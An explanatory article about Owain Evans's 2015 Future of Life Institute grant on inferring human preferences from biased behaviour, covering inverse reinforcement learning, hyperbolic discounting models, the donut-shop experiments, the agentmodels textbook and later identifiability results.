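# Owain Evans's 2015 Future of Life Institute grant on inferring human values

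## The grant and the question it funded

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston-based organisation concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, recommended $227,212 for a University of Oxford research project titled "Inferring Human Values: Learning 'Ought', not 'Is'". Owain Evans, then a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, led the project and worked on it with Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman of Stanford University. The project was in value learning, which aims to have AI systems learn what people value instead of having programmers specify it by hand. People's choices are evidence of what they want, but people often make systematic mistakes, and a system that assumes they always choose what they want will draw the wrong conclusions. Evans and the Stanford researchers aimed to build models that account for these mistakes. Evans now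 studies large language models and directs Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley.

### The 2015 grant round

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Elon Musk then announced a $10 million donation for research on keeping AI beneficial, and FLI set aside $6 million of it for a first call for proposals. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, read the first-round applications and concluded that $6 million would not cover all the promising ones. It added $1,186,000.

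FLI received almost 300 proposals and chose 37 teams. It has given two totals for the round. In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) announced a plan to award about $7 million over three years, which fits the sum of the two contributions. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* reports $6.5 million in awards made. The difference may be money that FLI planned to award but never paid out, though that is a guess. Evans's share was a little over 3 per cent of either total. The largest award was $1.5 million for a research centre under the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

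In *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Kumar (2015) counted three of the program's 37 projects as work on learning what humans prefer from their behaviour. Open Philanthropy named Evans, Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano as leaders of different approaches to value learning, and hoped that early attempts would inform later work if more advanced AI arrived. The main risk it saw in its own grant was that the research might contribute nothing useful to AI safety.

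Evans led the grant and is the only primary investigator listed in the Future of Life Institute (FLI) record, *Inferring Human Values*. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists Stuhlmüller of Stanford as his partner in this grant, dated 2015 to 2018, and in a second FLI grant that began in 2018. It does not list Goodman, also of Stanford, as a partner in either. But the project's main paper, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), credits FLI grant 2015-144846 with supporting all three of them. It also credits two American military funders, the Office of Naval Research for Goodman and DARPA for Goodman and Stuhlmüller.

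### From choices to preferences

Economists and AI researchers describe what a person wants with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the person values it. The team's later online textbook gives the example of Tom, who is choosing between two restaurants and cares only about pizza. His utility function gives pizza 10 and steak frites 0, so he chooses the Italian restaurant, which serves pizza, over the French one, which does not. When an action's outcome is uncertain, Tom multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility, and a rational agent takes the action with the highest one.

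Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means working out an agent's utility function from its observed actions. Much of the literature calls this a "reward function", treating reward and utility as the same thing. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) accepts that IRL is the primary paradigm of value learning, but objects to equating the two because in human psychology a reward is a basic good or bad experience, whereas utility is meant to cover the whole value of an outcome to a person.

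In the slides for a conference talk on the 2016 paper, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman gave a reason not to simply ask people what they want, which is that people act on preferences they cannot report in numbers, for instance when they plan a holiday in detail. They also argued for learning the utility function and not just the behaviour, because the function is the lasting cause and the behaviour is only its effect in particular circumstances. For example, a system that has learned that Tom likes pizza can still help him in a town he has never visited, whereas a system that has only copied his walk to the Italian restaurant cannot.

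Real choices are not as tidy as Tom's. If an observer assumes that Tom always takes the best option, a single plate of steak frites is enough to rule out every utility function that favours pizza. Researchers in IRL therefore commonly assume softmax choice, a model in which better actions are more likely but the agent may take any action, with errors that are random:

C(a; s) ∝ exp(α · EU)

C(a; s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, and EU is the expected utility of that action. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities, one computes the exponential for every available action and divides each by their sum. The number α sets the amount of noise. At α = 0 the agent picks at random, and as α grows, the probability that it picks the best action approaches 1. With Tom's utilities, Tom goes to the French restaurant about one evening in 22,000 at α =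 1 and about 27 evenings in 100 at α = 0.1.

Evans and colleagues infer preferences by inverting such a model with Bayes' rule. The observer starts from a prior, a probability for each candidate utility function before any choices are in. For each candidate, the softmax formula gives the probability of the choices that the person in fact made. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that everything adds up to one, produces the posterior, the probabilities of the hypotheses once the evidence has come in:

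P(U | actions) ∝ P(actions | U) · P(U)

Suppose an observer takes α to be 0.1 and thinks Tom is equally likely to value pizza at 10 and steak at 0, or the reverse. One visit to the Italian restaurant raises the probability of the pizza hypothesis from 50 to 73 per cent, and three visits raise it to 95 per cent. Two visits to the Italian restaurant and one to the French leave it at 73 per cent, because the French visit cancels one of the Italian ones. Occasional odd choices therefore do little harm to the inference, provided they are random.

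### The smoker who wants to quit

That assumption is fair for some errors. A person who throws a ball at a target misses sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other. The textbook's counterexample is Fred, who smokes every day, has tried several times to quit and still wants to. He knows what smoking does to health and knows from experience what the cravings are like.

The calculation used for Tom gives the wrong answer for Fred. One hypothesis is that Fred values smoking at 10 and abstaining at 0, and the other is the reverse, with α again at 0.1. Each day of smoking multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by about 2.7, so after a week they are roughly 1,100 to 1. Further weeks only make the wrong answer more certain. Letting α vary and attributing Fred's smoking to heavy noise doesn't help. Under softmax choice, an agent with two options takes the better one at least half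 the time, so a person who preferred abstaining would smoke seven days running with a probability of at most 1 in 128. A person who liked smoking and rarely erred would do it almost every time. Softmax choice can describe a contented smoker or an erratic one, but not Fred, who smokes consistently even though he would prefer to abstain.

In the text that StampyAI reproduces, Evans and the other textbook authors reject one defense of the model, that a craving might make Fred temporarily believe smoking is worth it and that this belief fades into regret after the cigarette. They reply that a rational agent changes its beliefs in response to evidence, and a craving changes what Fred wants for the moment without giving him evidence about the world.

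Evans and colleagues point out that a model could predict such a person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what the person values. Checking an IRL system in the usual way, by how well it predicts new choices, would not expose the mistake, because the system would correctly predict the smoking. They propose including the person's error in the model. Once the model includes temptation, Fred's nicotine patches and discarded packets can count as signs that he wants to quit, and his daily smoking no longer outweighs them.

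Evans's proposal, which Kumar (2016) reprinted for FLI in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, pointed to other errors besides temptation. These included poor planning (people often find worse routes than Google Maps because they cannot compare as many) and ignorance of how one's surroundings work. Each of these errors biases choices in a consistent direction, so averaging over more choices does not remove it.

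### "Ought" and "is"

Evans did not explain the project's title in the summary or the abstract that FLI published. Fred's case suggests that "is" refers to what people do, such as Fred's smoking, and "ought" to what they would themselves want without ignorance, poor planning and temptation, which for Fred is not to smoke. Evans had discussed a related distinction, between actual and informed preferences, in a 2015 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*. Informed preferences are roughly those a person would have if they knew the relevant facts.

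The wording recalls David Hume, who observed in the eighteenth century that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. The project does not depend on proving Hume wrong, because what Fred prefers is a fact about Fred, and no moral duty follows from it. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) illustrates the fallacy with the argument that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. The paper also rejects repairing such arguments by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the preferences they observe, because people regularly behave in ways no machine should imitate. Even if a system inferred a swindler's preferences perfectly, whether anyone should help the swindler would remain an open question.

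A narrower form of Hume's difficulty does apply to the project, though. Fred craves a cigarette but also wants to quit, and there has to be some reason to count the wish to quit as his preference and the craving as the error, rather than the reverse. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the general argument, with IRL among its targets, that no amount of data about what people chose can settle what they ought to have chosen. Fred's choices therefore can't settle which of his wants counts. In a model of temptation, the researchers decide this when they specify which part of his behaviour is bias. They then need a way to check that decision from outside the model, and the proposal suggested asking people about their own preferences.

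### What Evans promised, and what already existed

The proposal contains four undertakings:

- to develop algorithms that learn people's preferences from their choices while allowing for limited planning and for bias;
- to test those algorithms on real-world data;
- to compare the algorithms' inferences with people's own judgements about their preferences;
- to investigate whether this approach could enable an AI to learn the entirety of human values.

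The exact terms matter for judging the results. Real-world data means records of choices people made in their lives, which are a harder test than an invented scenario. "Own judgements" means Fred's view of what Fred wants, which is a different kind of evidence from a bystander's opinion of Fred. The last undertaking was to study a theoretical question, so a well-argued "no" would have fulfilled it.

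Evans had worked on related problems before the grant. In 2009, Evans, Goodman and four others published a paper on how people infer whether one agent means to help or hinder another. A year later, Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum published *Learning Structured Preferences*, which already used the method described above: a softmax rule for choice (there called Luce choice), a prior over utility functions, and Bayes' rule to infer utilities from choices. They studied how people infer preferences over goods that interact. For example, two brands of cherry soda can replace each other, while a bicycle frame is of little use without wheels. In one story, John had chosen a holiday with three days on the beach and four on a cruise over one with four days on the beach and two on a cruise. The question was whether he should now choose five days of each, or eight on the beach and two on the cruise.

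The researchers put questions of this kind to 480 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The matching utility function fitted people's answers best in all four scenarios with goods that replace each other, in three of the four with goods that need each other, and in only one of the three with goods in between, such as John's holiday. Simple rules of thumb, such as "take the bundle with more of the favourite good", also reproduced the broad pattern of the answers, although the utility models better predicted how strongly people favoured one bundle over another. The evidence that people reason about each other with utility functions was therefore only suggestive. The agents in this model also err only at random, so it would have failed on Fred's case.

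Evans went further in the second chapter of his thesis, developing models for learning the preferences of agents with false beliefs and of agents who are inconsistent over time. He wrote the agents as short programs that others could extend. The 2016 paper covers the same two kinds of error. FLI expected most of its projects to start by September 2015, and according to Kumar, the conference accepted that paper in the autumn. The first of the four undertakings was therefore well advanced when the grant began.

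## Inferring what people want despite false beliefs and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* appeared in February 2016 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. Evans and colleagues modelled a person who can hold false beliefs, for instance about which shops are open, and can give in to temptation. They then inferred from the person's actions what the person values, believes and finds tempting. They tried this on short walks through a small imaginary town, and compared the results with the judgements of people who saw the same walks.

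### Why plans change as rewards come near

Evans and colleagues represent temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full worth, and k sets how steeply the value falls. In their example, an agent chooses between $100 and $110 a day later. Suppose k = 1 and each step is a day. If the $100 is available today, the $110 is worth only 110/2 = $55, so the agent takes the $100. If the $100 is 30 days away and the $110 is 31 days away, they are worth 100/31 = $3.23 and 110/32 = $3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum, but takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

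With k = 1, the change of mind comes well before that day. Nine days before the $100 is due, both options are worth $10, and after that the smaller one is worth more. A k of 1 is extreme, since it makes a dollar tomorrow worth fifty cents today, but any k above 0.1 also produces a reversal.

Under exponential discounting, the usual assumption in economics, preferences do not reverse as the rewards get closer. A reward loses the same fraction of its value with each day of delay, so the ratio between the values of the two sums stays the same however far off they are. Someone who prefers the $110 a month ahead still prefers it on the day. The team's textbook, in StampyAI's copy, cites a proof by the economist Robert Strotz that in continuous time only exponential discounting keeps the best plan from changing as time passes.

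*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on AI systems with a duty to act in someone's interest, treats hyperbolic discounting as an empirical fact about people and lists the resulting inconsistency among the obstacles to learning a person's "true" objective. But a preference reversal does not prove that someone was tempted. People who can only guess how good a distant reward will be may also discount it hyperbolically, and unlike people who fear temptation, they would have no reason to restrict their later choices in advance.

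### Alice, Beth and the donut shop

Discounting fixes how much an agent cares about later rewards, but planning also depends on what the agent expects to do later. Evans and colleagues give the value of an action a in situation s, when the agent imagines taking it d steps from now, as

EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(a′; s′, d + 1)]

The first term is the discounted utility of the action itself. The second is the expected value of everything that follows, where s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action the agent expects to take there, and E averages over the possibilities. To compute the second term, one applies the same formula at each later step until the walk ends.

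The agent chooses by the softmax rule, and C(s, d) stands for its choice in situation s when it counts delays from d. Two kinds of agent differ only in how they predict a′:

- the Naive agent draws a′ from C(s′, d + 1);
- the Sophisticated agent draws a′ from C(s′, 0).

The Naive agent assumes that its later self will weigh rewards by their delay from today. The Sophisticated agent knows that its later self will measure delay from its own present, and so will be fully tempted by whatever is then close. When either agent acts, the delay d is 0, so only the Sophisticated agent predicts its own behaviour correctly.

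The paper's example is set in a town with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Alice is a Naive agent and Beth is a Sophisticated one, and both value the cafe above the donuts. The short route to the cafe passes a donut shop, and a longer route avoids it. Each restaurant can give some of its utility on arrival and some a step later, so donuts can give pleasure immediately and a healthy meal can bring benefits afterwards.

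This example uses illustrative numbers that are not from the paper, with k = 1 and no random errors. A donut is worth 10 and is three steps from the fork between the two routes. The cafe is worth 24, which the agent feels at step 6 on the short route or step 8 on the detour.

At the fork, Alice values the cafe at 24/7 = 3.4 and the donut at 10/4 = 2.5. She expects to keep preferring the cafe, so she takes the short route. After two steps, she values the donut slightly more, at 10/2 = 5 compared with 24/5 = 4.8 for the cafe. At the door of the donut shop, she values the donut at 10 and the cafe at 24/4 = 6, so she goes in.

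Beth foresees all this, so she expects the short route to end with a donut, worth 2.5 from where she stands, and the detour to end at the cafe, worth 24/9 ≈ 2.7. She therefore takes the detour. If the longer road were closed, she would expect to end up eating donuts and would go straight to the donut shop's other branch, which is a little closer to her starting point. She would risk the short route only if she valued the cafe at more than 40, which would be enough for her to walk past the donut shop without going in.

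In this model, the agent's preferences are its undiscounted utilities, so Alice's donut counts as a mistake. The researchers use this assumption to decide between Fred's two wants. Their agents either discount hyperbolically or don't discount at all, so the model can't represent a person who consistently prefers good things sooner and never reverses a plan. The later textbook acknowledges that people may have this kind of time preference and recommends that models be able to represent it.

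### From a walk back to a preference

To run the reasoning backwards, Evans and colleagues describe each possible agent by five items:

θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α)

Here p(s) is the agent's initial beliefs about the world, such as the probability that a shop is open, and U is its utility function. Y is the agent's type, which can be non-discounting, Naive or Sophisticated. The parameter k is the steepness of discounting, and α is the noise parameter of the softmax rule. The researchers then apply Bayes' rule as before, but to whole agents instead of utility functions alone.

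The prior is uniform and independent for each item, so before seeing a walk, the observer treats every value within set limits as equally likely, and learning one item's value would not change the observer's beliefs about the others. Seeing a walk can make those beliefs depend on each other.

The team wrote its agents in WebPPL, which probmods' *Introduction* describes as a probabilistic programming language based on JavaScript. A probabilistic program contains random choices. Researchers can run it forwards to predict behaviour, or invert it to infer what caused the behaviour they observed. The program for the Naive agent consists of two short functions, one that picks an action and one that computes its expected utility, and each calls the other, as in the formula above. Changing "delay + 1" to 0 in one place makes the agent Sophisticated. The practical attraction is that a researcher who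 wants to add another bias rewrites the agent and leaves the inference to the language. (WebPPL has since fallen out of active maintenance, according to GitPedia's *Agentmodels.org*.)

For the inference, the team divided each continuous quantity into a grid of values and had the computer score every combination. Kumar called the inference approximate. The grid does approximate the continuous quantities, but the enumeration over it is exact. The method suits small problems because each added quantity multiplies the number of combinations. Six quantities with ten values each make a million agents to score.

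Under the model, Alice's walk implies that she is either very erratic or Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, because otherwise she would have gone to the nearer branch, but not by enough to resist the donuts. Suppose in the illustration that the fork is two steps from her starting point and the nearer branch is four. If a donut is worth 10 to her, her walk then implies that the cafe is worth between 18 and 40.

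A false belief could also explain Beth's walk. A hypothetical third walker, Carol, feels no temptation, likes noodles best and is certain that the noodle shop is open. She takes the detour to get noodles, finds the shop closed and continues to the cafe, so her route is identical to Beth's. The model represents Carol's mistake by giving her a probability for each state of the world, which she updates by Bayes' rule as she observes things. It then averages expected utility over those probabilities.

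An observer who sees only the track cannot tell Beth from Carol, so the posterior includes both explanations. An agent who firmly believed the noodle shop was open probably has a high utility for noodles, but the walk carries no information about that utility if she knew the shop was closed. Beth's preferences and her discounting are linked in a similar way. If she cared little for the cafe, she would have gone directly for donuts, and if she cared a great deal relative to k, she could have walked past them without giving in. Inferring only the single best explanation would lose these connections.

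More observations can distinguish between the explanations if the circumstances vary. Freeman (2016), in *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination*, proved such a result for people who must complete a task. An extra opportunity to do the task can make a naive person finish later and a sophisticated person finish earlier, even if neither uses it. The naive person plans to use the extra opportunity but then lets it pass, while the sophisticated person foresees this and finishes first.

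In the paper's example with several observations, an agent takes three walks, eating donuts on two and reaching the cafe on the third by Beth's detour. Evans and colleagues report that their model gives a 0.59 probability that the agent prefers the cafe. A Sophisticated agent who prefers the cafe may still go for donuts when it cannot avoid passing them, so the donut visits are only weak evidence against that preference. The detour is needlessly long unless the agent is avoiding something. A model without temptation infers that the agent prefers donuts and must attribute the detour to noise, which also makes its predictions about the agent's next actions vague.

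Still, a probability of 0.59 is not far from even odds, and it depends on the prior. It rises if the researchers assume that very erratic agents are rare, because the detour is then less likely to be an accident.

### What people made of the same walks

Alice and Beth are fictional, so nobody can check what they really want. The researchers used other people's judgement as the standard, reasoning that people are good at reading one another in simple, familiar situations. Kumar reports that they surveyed hundreds of people on Mechanical Turk and treated the answers as a "gold standard".

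In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate information about the town, and they had seen two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. They rated four explanations of the walk from 1 to 3. For Alice, the explanations were temptation, a wish for variety, a preference for donuts and the cafe being too far away. For Beth, they were avoiding temptation, a wish for variety, a liking for walks and wanting to try the noodle shop. People rated temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth.

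The set-up favoured temptation as the explanation, because the instructions ruled out ignorance and the earlier walks counted against a simple love of donuts. However, the researchers took the four explanations from a pilot study in which people explained the walks in their own words, rather than inventing them.

Participants in the second experiment, unlike those in the first, saw no earlier walks and did not know how well informed the walker was. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk in writing and 40 explained a version of Beth's in which the noodle shop was closed. The researchers sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and "other". For the model, they calculated how probable the walk was among agents with each property. A false belief in Alice's case, for example, meant giving the nearer donut shop less than a 15 per cent chance of being open.

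Without the earlier hints, false beliefs and plain preferences scored higher than temptation as explanations, both among the participants and in the model. Temptation scores lower in the model because only a narrow range of utilities leads a tempted agent to walk as Alice or Beth did. An agent who has never heard of the nearer donut shop will walk to the farther one under almost any utilities that favour donuts. Evans and colleagues point out that the participants and the model agreed on the three highest-scoring explanations in both cases. But the fourth category was "other", so this agreement mostly confirms that the researchers had modelled the explanations people commonly give.

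In the third experiment, which bears most directly on preferences, fifty people saw the three walks described above, with two visits to the donut shop and one to the cafe, and judged which the walker preferred. Evans and colleagues report that 54 per cent chose the cafe (95 per cent confidence interval plus or minus 7 points), compared with 0.59 for the model. They conclude that most participants, like the model, inferred a preference for the cafe.

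The data do not support that conclusion, because the stated interval of 47 to 61 per cent includes an even split. The interval also looks too narrow. If each person gave one answer, 54 per cent is 27 people out of 50, and the standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46/50), or about 7 points. A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors on each side, from 40 to 68 per cent. Fifty tosses of a fair coin would produce 27 or more heads about one time in three.

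The comparison with 0.59 also has a problem because 0.59 is a degree of confidence, while the other figure is a share of people. If all 50 participants had been 59 per cent sure of the cafe and had named the likelier option, the share would have been 100 per cent. The two figures should match only if people choose each answer with a probability equal to their confidence in it.

The experiment does count against a cruder theory, that people assume a person's most frequent choice is also their favorite. If that were true, nearly everyone should have said donuts, but only 46 per cent did. Some of the others may have reasoned about temptation in the way the model describes, and some may have been guessing, but a share so close to half doesn't show how many did each.

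### Small worlds and strangers' preferences

All three experiments take place in a tiny grid with a handful of restaurants, where the researchers chose the streets and the possible mistakes. In the slides for their talk, Evans and colleagues said they wanted to show that ignoring biases leads to errors even in simple, everyday scenarios. The examples show that such errors are possible, but not how often they occur in records of real choices or whether enumeration would still be feasible with many more options.

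The participants also had information that the model lacked. The program represents the cafe and the donut shop as locations with numbers attached, but the names "vegetarian cafe" and "donut chain store" already suggest virtue and temptation to a person. Some participants may therefore have inferred the explanation from the names rather than the route. Repeating the experiment with neutral names would have separated the effect of the names from that of the route.

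A larger gap is that the participants judged a stranger's preferences rather than their own. Their agreement with the model is evidence that its inferences roughly match those of onlookers, who can be wrong about what someone wants. The proposal included a comparison with people's judgements about their own preferences, which would have required questioning real walkers.

Evans and colleagues called the paper a first step and named two priorities for further work: applying the approach in more realistic domains, and finding an alternative to human preference inferences as the standard for evaluating algorithms. They hoped that AI systems would eventually help people with choices where their values are complex and their decisions far from optimal. A stranger's guess about what someone wants is least reliable in those cases. A system that understood someone better than strangers do would score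 worse on the paper's test, because the test compared algorithms' inferences with strangers' guesses.

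## The online textbook and the risk of modelling people wrongly

People can fail to choose what they want because of temptation, a false belief or an inability to think far enough ahead. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman modelled the third kind of error in *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (2015). Stuhlmüller's personal homepage lists the paper as a poster at a workshop on bounded optimality, the study of how well an agent can do with limited time and memory, at the 2015 machine-learning conference NIPS.

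Kumar reports that the paper covered people who judge plans by simulating a sample of possible futures, people who look only a few steps ahead, and a new scenario about procrastination. The researchers showed that an algorithm that assumes people choose optimally makes mistakes in everyday scenarios like these, and that the mistakes can get arbitrarily bad.

### A textbook with working code

Both of the team's papers were short, and in spring 2016 Evans began an online textbook to explain the method in full. He wrote *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (Agentmodels.org) with Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier (a software engineer) and Daniel Filan (then a research assistant). Kumar gives two reasons why the four wrote it. They wanted to introduce IRL to people who knew mathematics and programming but not AI, because they had seen similar material draw such people into AI safety. They also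 wanted to give AI researchers the software and detail that the papers had no room for. FHI, Evans's institute at Oxford, credits grants from FLI and Alexander Tamas, so the FLI money paid for only part of the book.

The book starts with a choice between two restaurants and builds up to walks through a town, agents who have to explore, agents with biases, and finally the inference of preferences from behaviour. Readers can edit and run its WebPPL programs in the browser. In one exercise, they see the walks of a Naive and a Sophisticated agent and have to find, with pen and paper, a single set of utilities that explains both.

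Stuhlmüller planned to use the book at a summer school on probabilistic programming that DARPA ran in August 2016. The probmods site points students to the book's introduction to WebPPL. *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, a page from CBMM, a research centre at MIT, recommends the book as further reading.

The online textbook was never finished. In StampyAI's copy, planned chapters on inference techniques are empty stubs. The existing chapters were still online in June 2026. According to GitPedia, the maintainers have frozen the site's version of WebPPL at a 2019 build so that the examples keep working. GitPedia's *Webppl* dates WebPPL's last release to April 2019.

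### People who look only a few steps ahead

A myopic agent plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, and the textbook describes two versions. The "reward-myopic" agent acts as if everything will end after that number of steps. The "update-myopic" agent counts all future rewards but assumes that it will learn nothing new after that point.

To see how the second mistake leads to worse choices, suppose someone in a foreign city knows of a restaurant of quality 3. A few blocks away are two others, one of quality 5 and one of quality 0, and looking through the window would show which is which. A good planner walks over and looks. An update-myopic agent that plans too few steps ahead expects to choose between them without knowing which is better, for an average quality of 2.5, so it settles for the known restaurant or tries somewhere nearer.

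Myopic planning takes much less computation than optimal planning and often works nearly as well. The textbook also cites evidence that the update-myopic model fits how people behave in simple gambling games with unknown odds.

Myopia matters for inference because it gives a second explanation for why someone never tries anything new. In the textbook's example, a person repeatedly chooses between two options. The first always gives chocolate. The person thinks the second has a 30 per cent chance of always giving champagne and a 70 per cent chance of always giving nothing. Champagne is worth 20 to them, and the observer wants to infer what chocolate is worth to them.

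Suppose the person takes the chocolate. If they plan optimally and have two choices to make, chocolate must be worth more than 9.2 to them. If they have ten choices, it must be worth more than 16.2, because finding champagne on the first choice would let them choose it nine more times. But if they look only one step ahead, chocolate only has to be worth more than the immediate gamble, whose expected value is 0.3 × 20 = 6, however many choices remain. An observer who assumes optimal planning will therefore overestimate how much a short-sighted person values chocolate, and by more as the number of choices grows.

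### Leaving the work to the last day

In the textbook's procrastination problem, a person has a dull task and a deadline. Doing the work carries a penalty of 1 and brings a reward R one day later, and each day of waiting takes 0.1 off the reward. The observer knows both penalties and has to infer R. There are ten days, and the reward can arrive no later than the tenth, so a person who delays as long as possible waits for eight days and works on the ninth.

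Someone who doesn't discount should work on the first day if R is above 1, and never if it is below 1. A Naive hyperbolic discounter can behave quite differently. Take R = 4 and k = 2, which are both among the values that the textbook's program considers. On the first day, the person compares:

- working now: −1 + 4/3 = 0.33
- working tomorrow: −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45

Putting the work off by a day makes it feel 0.67 less unpleasant and makes the reward feel only 0.55 smaller, so the person waits, fully expecting to work tomorrow. The next day, waiting again seems better than working. The ninth day is the last chance to work, and working is then worth −1 + 3.2/3 = 0.07, slightly better than nothing, so the person does it.

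The textbook runs two models on this record. The first assumes the person has no bias, only softmax noise. The second also allows for Naive discounters. When two days remain, the first model puts almost all its probability on R being below 1 and gives last-minute work a probability of 0.005. The second gives it about 0.2. That probability is no higher because the person might be unbiased and not care about the task, or might discount so steeply that they won't do the work even at the end.

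Once the person has done the work, the first model has to account for someone who values the task but passed up many chances to do it. Its new estimate is that the person is extremely noisy and that R is far above 1. The estimate of R has mostly returned to where it started, because the eight rewards in the program's prior average 4.4 and a very noisy person's choices carry little information about R. The second model's estimate of the noise barely changes, and its estimate of R becomes much higher than before, which is closer to what most people would conclude.

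The two explanations also lead to different predictions about the person's next assignment. A very noisy person has about an even chance of starting on the first day, while a Naive discounter will leave it until the last day again.

This problem also shows how the mistakes can get arbitrarily bad. Leaving out the small cost of waiting, a Naive discounter puts the work off whenever

−1 + R/(1 + k) < −1/(1 + k) + R/(1 + 2k)

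which simplifies to R < 1 + 2k. With k = 50, a person who values the finished task at 100 times the cost of the work still delays it. Until the last day, the first model would take that person to value it at less than the cost.

### When the richer model is wrong too

The second model also has limitations, because the only biased people it includes are Naive. A Sophisticated person with the same R = 4 and k = 2 would work on the second day, because they foresee that waiting longer would lead to several more days of delay. A Naive person who waits on the first day has slightly more reason to wait on the second, because the reward has shrunk. The model can therefore explain the Sophisticated person's behaviour only as noise.

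A more ordinary case is someone who waits eight days because they are busy with other work. Their record is identical to the procrastinator's, so the second model would infer steep discounting and a reward of roughly 4 or more. But a busy person without any bias would do the work on the ninth day for any reward above 1.8. An assistant that relied on the model's inference might try to protect the person from a temptation they don't have.

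These are cases of misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model of a person and how the person decides. Evans and Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, discussed the problem in a 2017 blog post that reuses the procrastination example. A model can predict people well and still be wrong about their values, as with Fred, and they argue that long-term plans make this more likely.

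In one of their examples, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A system that models the person as enjoying boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A system that models the goal correctly could in principle predict all 100, but if it is slightly wrong about how the person pursues the goal, it may get two or three days wrong and score worse. Choosing between the systems by predictive accuracy would then favour the one that is wrong about the person's values. The mistake would become visible if a shortcut to the goal appeared, because the first system would predict that the person carries on with the boring task.

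One objection is that a person working towards a goal does the boring task in a particular way, so a system that understood the goal could predict those details. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable but point to language modelling, where researchers expected models that represent the tree structure of grammar to predict better than models that treat text as a plain sequence of words, but the sequence models did better. This example shows that a more accurate model of the mechanism doesn't always predict better, though it can't show how often the same would happen with human plans.

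They also worry that internet services mostly hold short records of many people, and that even long records leave out what happens offline. A log might show that a student read course notes every evening but not that the student was preparing for an exam. Rohin Shah, a value learning researcher who included the post in a series for the Alignment Forum, noted that some of these concerns are practical. They would disappear if the observer knew what the person would do in every possible situation (the person's entire policy).

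Steinhardt and Evans's last example, a smoker called Bob, is harder to resolve. Unlike Fred, who wants to quit, Bob would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or sure that he would relapse. Steinhardt and Evans still think that he doesn't value smoking, but more data on his smoking couldn't prove it.

### One behaviour, three explanations

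Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Evans at FHI, and Sören Mindermann turned this worry into a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They split a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both parts. Any behaviour at all fits at least three explanations:

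- a rational planner with reward R;
- an anti-rational planner, which always does the worst it can, with reward −R;
- an indifferent planner, which produces the behaviour regardless of reward, with a reward of zero everywhere.

Tom's visit to the Italian restaurant could mean that he loves pizza and is good at getting it, that he hates pizza and is equally good at acting against his own preferences, or that he wants nothing and goes there by reflex. The softmax formula from the start of the project allows the second explanation, because the probability of an action depends on α · EU, and reversing the signs of both α and every utility leaves the product unchanged. This also holds for a long plan, because the expected utility of each later step changes sign too.

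This is a problem of identifiability. Even unlimited data of this kind couldn't single out one explanation, because all three imply the same behaviour in every situation. The choice matters because a system that helped Tom to get −R would be working against him as effectively as possible.

The second half of the theorem shows that the natural response, preferring the simplest explanation, gives no reason to choose the true account of a person and may count against it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that implements it. Turning the rational explanation into the anti-rational one takes little more than two minus signs, so their programs are almost equally long. The indifferent planner needs only a description of the behaviour. The true account has to produce the behaviour and also separate the person's wants from their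 mistakes, so its program can't be much shorter than the other three and is probably longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that learning preferences is hopeless. They conclude that researchers have to add what they call normative assumptions, which say what counts as a want and what counts as an error, and which observation of behaviour can't supply. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. They cite Evans's work as an attempt to deal with particular human failings, and the textbook's models show what adding assumptions involves in practice:

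- People tend towards what they want. All five values of α in the procrastination program are positive, which excludes the anti-rational person.
- Utilities belong to a few outcomes, such as eating at the noodle shop or finishing the task, and don't change over time. This excludes a "want" to do exactly what one did.
- Errors come from a short list: random noise, false beliefs, hyperbolic discounting and myopia.
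- The undiscounted utilities are the person's real preferences, as they were for Alice.

Few people would dispute the first of these, and it is enough to rule out the idea that Tom hates pizza. The last two are riskier. The third gives the wrong answer for a busy person who looks like a procrastinator, and the fourth leads the observer to judge Bob's smoking a mistake before seeing him do anything.

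### Learning the biases from data

If researchers can't list every human bias correctly, a computer might learn the biases instead. Shah and three colleagues tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They trained a neural network to act as the planner, using simulated agents in small grid worlds. The agents included Naive and Sophisticated hyperbolic discounters like those in Evans's papers, which Shah and his colleagues cite.

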